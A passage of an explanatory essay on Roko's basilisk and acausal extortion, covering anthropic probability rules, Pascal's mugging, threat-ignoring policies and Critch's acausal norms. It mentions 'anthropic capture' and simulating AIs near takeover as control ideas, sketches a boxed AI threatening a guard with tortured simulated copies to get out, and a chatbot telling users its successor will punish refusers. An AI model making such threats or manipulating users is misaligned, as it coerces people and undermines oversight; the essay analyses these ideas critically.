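Enough copies can therefore outweigh almost any doubt about the story. If she thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would run a trillion copies, she would still have to be 99.9 percent sure that she was one of them. With self-sampling and the narrow reference class, however, her chance of being a copy can never exceed *p*.

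If someone has a 50 percent chance of being a simulated copy, and giving away their savings would reliably protect them from torture as a copy, doing so is worthwhile when the torture is more than twice as bad as losing the money. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the torture must be more than about 1,000 times as bad. Prolonged torture could be that bad, so the choice of rule for estimating the chance matters more for milder threats.

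Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, because both have consequences that are hard to accept. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million people if it lands tails, all in identical white rooms. Self-indication implies that someone who wakes up there should be almost certain the coin landed tails, while self-sampling implies that they should consider heads and tails equally likely. Many philosophers dislike the first answer, because a scientist who reasoned that way could become extremely confident in a theory merely because it implied that more people exist.

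Carlsmith accepts this consequence because he thinks self-sampling is worse. Self-sampling depends on a reference class, and nobody has a clear account of who belongs in it. Suppose God creates one human and nine chimps if a coin lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. Under self-sampling, a human who wakes up should think there is a 1-in-11 chance of heads if chimps belong in the class, and a 1-in-2 chance if they don't. Self-sampling can also make people extremely confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads, if tails would lead to the creation of many more people.

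*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes the usual test case. Researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. When she wakes, she should put the chance of heads at one third under self-indication and at one half under the usual version of self-sampling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* entry reports general agreement that the standard rules for updating probabilities need some amendment for such beliefs, but it describes several competing proposals. Two 2026 papers continue the dispute. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* calls self-indication controversial, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* considers further alternatives to both rules.

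### Copies made from old records

Elga's principle applies only if a copy's experiences feel exactly like the original's. An AI in 2060 would have to build its copies of the woman from surviving records and invent the rest, such as the ache in her knee or what she dreamed last night. If the records left only 100 yes-or-no details of her state of mind open, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to fill them in, so 1,000 guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. Current models struggle even with the far easier task of predicting a living person's survey answers.

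A defender could reply that a copy with invented memories would find them just as convincing, so the woman's vivid memory of last night doesn't prove she is real. But she would then be considering whether her past is a fiction, while Dr. Evil only doubts whether the past he remembers is his own. Elga assumes Dr. Evil is sure that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so he can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life.

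Elga also thinks people can reasonably give very little credence to the idea that their senses have misled them about the world in general. If the woman took seriously the idea that an AI had invented her past, she would have to doubt everything she had learned about AI too, including her reasons for expecting copies.

Counting copies that are only nearly the same doesn't help much. Weatherson imagines Dakota and 999 duplicates in a ring of coloured rooms, where the colours change so gradually that nobody can tell neighbouring rooms apart. If Dakota had to treat any two neighbouring rooms as equally likely to be hers, she would have to treat all the rooms that way, including the red one, even though she can see that hers is green. Weatherson thinks Elga could avoid this by defining similarity more strictly, but then it would be even harder for an imperfect copy to qualify.

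The argument works better when the copies are of an AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls one way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that such an AI would try to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Kovarik and colleagues point out that an AI agent perceives the world only as a stream of bits, which a simulator could in principle reproduce exactly. Developers already test such agents in simulations they can't tell from real use. Nobody has a comparable record of everything a person in 2010 saw, felt and remembered.

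### Whether she should care about the copies

The threat can move someone who thinks she might be a copy even if she doesn't care about other copies, because she would be giving away her savings to protect herself. If she is sure she is the original, perhaps because she thinks the records are too poor to copy her accurately, the threat can move her only if she cares what happens to the copies. In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil considers saying that he doesn't care about his duplicates, and that it's tough luck for any who are tortured.

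Whether that attitude makes sense depends partly on what a self is. *Realism about the external world* (2026) summarises two theories that Parfit discussed. According to the Ego Theory, a self is something fundamental that exists in addition to a person's mental states, while according to the Bundle Theory it emerges from them. A woman who accepts the Ego Theory can say that a copy is somebody else, however similar it is, or even that a simulation might have all her mental states with no self there to suffer. If she accepts the Bundle Theory, it is harder for her to explain why her own future should matter to her but an exact copy's shouldn't.

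Even if she were sure she wasn't a copy, she might pity the copies because they would suffer. But keeping her money doesn't cause the AI to torture any of them, since it treats each copy according to what that copy does. Under CDT, her pity is therefore no reason to give up the money. Under evidential or functional decision theory it might be, because copies accurate enough to reason as she does would make the same choice. This version of the argument therefore depends on a disputed decision theory again.

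### Rival simulators

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his and facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would have concluded that he was probably one of those brains and refused to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could have responded by creating thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could then have created millions.

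People might also use simulations to influence an AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity survives, it should simulate young AIs that are about to take over and reward the ones that leave people a small share of the universe. A real AI about to take over might then spare people in case it was in a simulation. A commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that "two can play this game." An AI that had already taken over could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self, and might be able to run far more of them than humanity could.

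Soares argued in the same discussion that the deal depends on whether the surviving humans could offer enough to make it worthwhile, and that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi largely agreed in the case of an AI that maximises expected utility, but thought the number might still sway an AI that reasons differently.

Suppose the woman in 2010 also faces a 0.1 percent chance that a different AI will run 1,000 copies of her and torture the ones that give their savings away. It might be a competitor whose creation the donation would delay, or an AI that wants to discourage people from giving in to threats. Under self-indication, and assuming that at most one of these AIs will exist, she has a one-in-three chance of being the original and the same chance of being in each set of copies. Giving would protect her from one AI and expose her to the other, so if the punishments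 are equally bad, she may as well keep her money.

The two chances are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and the defender can fairly say that more AIs might want people to have helped them than to have refused. But when the threatened harm is enormous, even a tiny difference between the chances outweighs her savings, so she has to know which chance is larger. Weatherson's worry about exact probabilities seems stronger here than in Al's case, because Al at least knows how the researchers set up the experiment.

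### What the AI would gain from the copies

By the time the AI runs any copies, the woman has already given her savings away or kept them. A copy can give only simulated money, which doesn't bring the real AI into existence any sooner. As with any other punishment, the AI could gain from a policy of punishing disobedient copies only if the woman's expectations tracked what it would really do. The possibility that she is a copy makes her easier to frighten but doesn't make her expectations more accurate.

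The Philosophy Defense Force was in a much better position. It existed at the same time as Dr. Evil, it could send him a message, and he knew that it never lied. An AI locked in a laboratory might try something similar by telling a guard that it was running a thousand copies of him and would torture any that didn't open the door. If the real guard opened the door, the AI would get out, but he might instead decide that an AI that makes such threats is too dangerous to leave switched on.

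Matolcsi's plan has a similar timing problem, because people would have to pay for the simulations after the danger had passed. Wei Dai objected that people today can't bind their future selves to pay, any more than a child can bind himself to spend his adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. That answer wouldn't apply to the future AI, because it would have no earlier self to make such a promise.

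An AI might still simulate people from the past for another reason, such as studying history. That would give the woman some reason to suspect she was a copy, but no particular reason to give her savings away. An AI studying what people did in 2010 would need the copies to behave as the originals had, and would gain nothing by punishing the ones that kept their money.

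## How beliefs about future AI affect people now

Premise 6 is that people would respond as the AI wants. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't tell them what it demands, so they have to guess, and their guesses have varied widely.

### Conflicting demands

The AI in Roko's thought experiment would punish people who knew about existential risks and gave too little to reducing them. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a LessWrong post, starts from a similar threat but argues that a rational person who believed the threat would try to speed up AI progress. A believer who worked on making AI safe might resign, and one without technical skills might undermine efforts to warn people about AI. Someone who gave their savings to AI safety research would therefore satisfy Roko's AI but might anger the AI in the 2026 post.

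Suppose two companies are racing to build the first superintelligent AI. A programmer who joins one of them slows the other down. If each AI would punish everyone who hadn't helped it, she can't satisfy both.

A defender might say that she should still take the threat seriously because the punishment could be so terrible. This argument resembles a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

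Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue. Pascal tries to protect himself by believing large promises less than small ones. If the mugger promises *x* happy days, Pascal puts the chance of getting them at

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by *x* always gives less than one millionth, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a happy day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ other people to silently make Pascal the same promise. With that many promises, the expected gain again grows without limit. Pascal could lower his probabilities further, but he would be choosing them just to get the answer he wanted.

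Hiller and Hasan's solution is to consider what might happen if Pascal refuses. Somebody else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he turned the mugger down. That is absurdly unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it any less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to one remote possibility and leave out the equally remote ones that favor refusing.

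This "many muggers" reply is based on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, which is that other gods might reward other people. One of them, a "perverse master", might even punish people for betting on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits this idea to a 1983 work by Martin.

Hiller and Hasan don't think people should ignore small probabilities in general. A single car journey, for example, has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a slight chance of making the world better, but the harm is more likely, so the two don't cancel out.

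Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* examines how much differences in probability between possible gods matter. Some critics of the wager think that any chance at all of a god who favours sceptics is enough to defeat it, because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness has infinite expected value. Duncan disagrees, because if one lottery ticket wins eternal happiness 999,999 times in a million and another wins it once in a million, everybody should want the first. He therefore treats salvation as an enormous but finite good. Christian belief is then, for all practical purposes, the better bet if a god who favours Christians is more likely than one who favours sceptics, but Duncan argues that we can't show this.

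The same comparison applies to a threat from an AI. A woman has to weigh the chance that an AI will punish her if she refuses to help against the chance that one will punish her if she helps. Suppose the punishment is a million times as bad as losing her savings. The table shows what she should do as the chance of being punished for helping varies.

| Chance of punishment if she refuses | Chance of punishment if she helps | Is helping worthwhile? |
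|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in a million | 0 in a million | Yes |
| 2,000 in a million | 1,998 in a million | Yes |
| 2,000 in a million | 2,000 in a million | No |
| 2,000 in a million | 2,003 in a million | No, helping is more dangerous |

To choose correctly in the last three rows, she would have to estimate both chances to within about a thousandth of their value, which nobody can do for machines that don't exist yet.

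Some demands may still be much more likely than others. Jackson and Rogers argue in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the many-gods objection fails against the wager itself. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* points out that a future AI is far less exotic than the mugger's magic, because it could appear on this planet within decades. It also describes wanting to exist as a fairly predictable preference for an AI.

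This point is reasonable and rules out many arbitrary demands, but it doesn't tell the programmer which company to join. Both AIs would want to exist, so by this argument, punishment becomes more likely whichever she chooses. One reply, in the 2026 post, is that AIs capable of competing for influence over people in the past could also agree on a common demand. People would then have to work out what AIs that don't yet exist would agree to.

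### Ignoring threats as a policy

People can avoid comparing these threats by ignoring all of them, as Yudkowsky advised in 2010. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another LessWrong post, applies the same idea to a version in which the mugger threatens to simulate and torture people. The problem disappears if the victim has committed to ignoring all blackmail. This policy doesn't help with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward, so people would still need the many-muggers reply for promises.

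Someone who ignores all threats from imagined future AIs gives an AI less reason to threaten them, and doesn't have to judge which threats are serious. A shop can get the same benefits from a sign saying that the staff can't open the safe. Robbers who read it have less reason to threaten anyone, and a frightened cashier doesn't have to judge which robbers are serious. But someone who gives in to one imagined AI gives any other AI that can predict this a reason to threaten them too.

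The policy has to allow ordinary demands, such as a barista's demand for payment. A bank that repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying isn't blackmailing her, because it would sell the house to get its money back even if it had no hope of changing her behaviour. An AI that tortured people for not having helped it would usually have no reason to do so apart from influencing behaviour.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that this advice comes too late for people who have already thought about the threat in depth. Its author asks readers to imagine giving the threat a 0.1 percent chance of being real, ignoring it, and then finding out that it was. None of the reassuring arguments is conclusive, and the author puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the torture won't happen.

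But an AI that punished people for speeding up AI would be just as terrible, and nobody can conclusively rule that out either. Someone who had to disprove every sufficiently awful possibility before acting could never act. These people can also still adopt the policy, because no AI has sent them a demand.

A commenter on the post suggested that researchers could investigate the subject more usefully by trying to write a program that reasons its way into believing that a possible AI is blackmailing it. Every step of the reasoning would then be explicit, so other people could check whether it was valid.

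### Norms instead of threats

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people worry too much about dealings with one particular AI. His *Acausal normalcy* (2023) discusses civilisations that can't communicate but might still reach agreements by reasoning about each other. In the usual story, each simulates the other, and one might make paperclips in exchange for the other looking after animals. But a full simulation of someone who is simulating you has to contain another simulation of you, and so on without end.

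Critch argues that the civilisations could use short proofs instead. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to keep a norm, such as not torturing anyone. Let *x* be the statement "we both keep the norm". Each agent follows the rule that it will keep the norm if it can prove "if *x* is provable, *x* is true". In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If someone could prove *x*, they could also prove the weaker statement "if *x* is provable, *x* is true", because it follows from *x*.
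2. Both agents would then keep the norm, because of their rule. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof of the statement in the agents' rule.
4. Both agents therefore keep the norm.

The 2026 post uses a similar idea to argue that an AI could influence people who have no detailed model of it, as long as they understand the small part of its reasoning that concerns the threat. The proof shows that a simple understanding can be enough, but only if each agent knows that the other follows the rule. People can't check this for an AI they have only imagined.

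Critch expects norms that many civilisations could accept to matter more than deals between two of them. He thinks a likely norm is respect for boundaries, such as asking for someone's consent before entering their home. Torturing people to influence their ancestors or their younger selves would presumably violate it. However, he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms.

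The 2026 post adds that AIs might apply their norms only to each other, much as people have rules against killing one another but still eat animals. All of this is speculative, but it makes a single blackmailer look less special, since many other parties might object to what it did.

### What is known about people's reactions

Most of the evidence about fear is anecdotal. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, wrote that about once a month a new user arrives on the site worried about Roko's basilisk or something similar. His estimate leaves out people who worry without posting, and it doesn't show what proportion of readers become frightened.

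According to Raemon, explanations rarely end the worry, because people find a case the explanation didn't cover or fear that they have misunderstood it and are still at risk. Raemon's impression is that many are in a loop where looking for reassurance keeps the anxiety going. One commenter, who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months, said this had happened to them.

In *Is acausal extortion possible*, a newcomer described a worry about simulations and asked whether their reasoning was mistaken. Someone advised them to check first whether fear was drawing their attention to the frightening interpretations or making them reason less carefully. This fits Hiller and Hasan's explanation of the mugger's trick, since a frightened person may think constantly about the AI that punishes people who refuse to help and never about the one that punishes people who help.

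Other reports are second-hand. A few people told Critch that thinking about the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* quotes Roko's claim that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had terrible nightmares about an AI punishing people.

We can't tell from these accounts how often the idea causes anxiety and how often it attracts people who were already anxious. Raemon mentions both possibilities, and knows roughly 100 people who take the underlying theory seriously without worrying about extortion.

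Raemon advises people who are distressed to spend less time trying to solve the problem and more on something else that interests them. Sleep, exercise, time with friends and talking to a friend in person may help. Raemon also recommends seeing a therapist, and a commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand the theory to help with the anxiety. Raemon suggests that people who can't stop thinking about the problem ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. These suggestions are guesses, because Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

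Fearing the AI also doesn't mean doing what it supposedly wants. The people in these accounts mostly asked for reassurance. Roko responded to his own argument by opposing a particular AI design, and Yudkowsky deleted the post. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by it."

Small precautions wouldn't tell us much about premise 6 either. Someone might say "please" to a chatbot in case a later one punishes rudeness, but this takes little effort, and many people would be polite anyway. It doesn't show that they would give up their savings for the same reason. Group behaviour is also difficult to interpret. If the members of a commune believe in Roko's basilisk and in a dozen other unusual ideas, we can't easily tell which idea explains what they do.

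### Beliefs that come true

If some people did help build an AI because they were afraid of it, they would have got the idea from what other people chose to say in posts, articles and conversations. Roko's post and the 2026 post describe AIs with different demands, and no future AI influenced either set. Unless their beliefs tracked what the real AI would be like, the same people would have felt the same fear even if it turned out to be harmless.

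The belief that a punishing AI is inevitable could come true because people act on it. If a rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The later failure didn't start the rumour. In the same way, engineers convinced of this might hurry to build a punishing AI, because each feared being punished for not helping.

If people did build the AI in the story, it would behave as they expected only because they had designed it to. A different story might have led them to build a different AI.

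According to the 2026 post, the number of deeply disturbed people is a reason to think the threat would work, since some of them seem likely to act on it. That might give someone today a reason to spread the story, but it gives a future AI no reason to torture anyone.

### Requests on behalf of a successor

Existing AI systems, and the companies that make them, can persuade people to help a future system in ordinary ways. A company can offer engineers high salaries to work on its next model. A chatbot could ask its users to share their data, or to write to a politician about a law that would delay its successor. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, an AI raised more for a charity than professional fundraisers did, so a chatbot's requests might well have some effect.

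These requests avoid the problem of conflicting demands because the company or chatbot can specify exactly what people are being asked to do. It can also see who refuses and try another argument. The people it asks can question the company, compare its promises with its past conduct, and sometimes take it to court.

A company could promise that its next model will give early supporters free access for life, and then train the model to do so. If outsiders can inspect the training, their expectations will depend partly on how the model will really behave. This is probably the closest that people can come to responding to a future AI's real policy, but it requires someone who exists before those people decide, can shape the later system and can tell them about it.

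Someone could also exploit people's beliefs about future AI. For example, a chatbot might tell an anxious user that its successor will remember everyone who refused to help. This would be manipulation by the existing chatbot. Developers could test for such behaviour and retrain the chatbot, since they can study both it and its users now.

### When AIs deal with one another

Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal threats probably don't work between AIs and humans. But in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he says he is "pretty worried" about what happens after advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. The argument that these threats probably don't work depends on human limitations, so it would no longer apply.

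Two advanced AIs might know each other well enough to cooperate, as two FairBots do, but the same knowledge could make one AI's threats against the other credible. An AI managing resources for humanity might give some to a blackmailer, and people would lose out even though nobody had threatened them directly.

Wei Dai also doubts that anyone can yet predict how such AIs would behave towards one another. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, he asked why civilisations would settle on shared norms rather than merge their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging could let one agent exploit another by exaggerating its own preferences.

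Suppose two AIs are dividing 10 units of energy, and each gets one unit of utility per unit of energy. One of them then rewrites itself to get 100 units of utility per unit of energy. If they choose the division with the highest total utility, the rewritten AI gets all the energy. If they choose the division with the highest product of their utilities, each gets 5 units of energy, because the rewrite makes every possible product 100 times larger and doesn't change which one is highest. So AIs considering a merger would need to agree on how to combine their goals.

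Wei Dai adds that most of the parties to such dealings may be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, with goals their makers never wanted. If so, we have less reason to expect their norms to resemble ordinary human decency.

He thinks people probably won't solve these philosophical problems soon without help from superintelligence. He therefore wants AI systems to get better at philosophy as they get better at other things, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes rather than defer to them. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. An AI that is brilliant at engineering but poor at philosophy might give in to a threat that a wiser AI would ignore.
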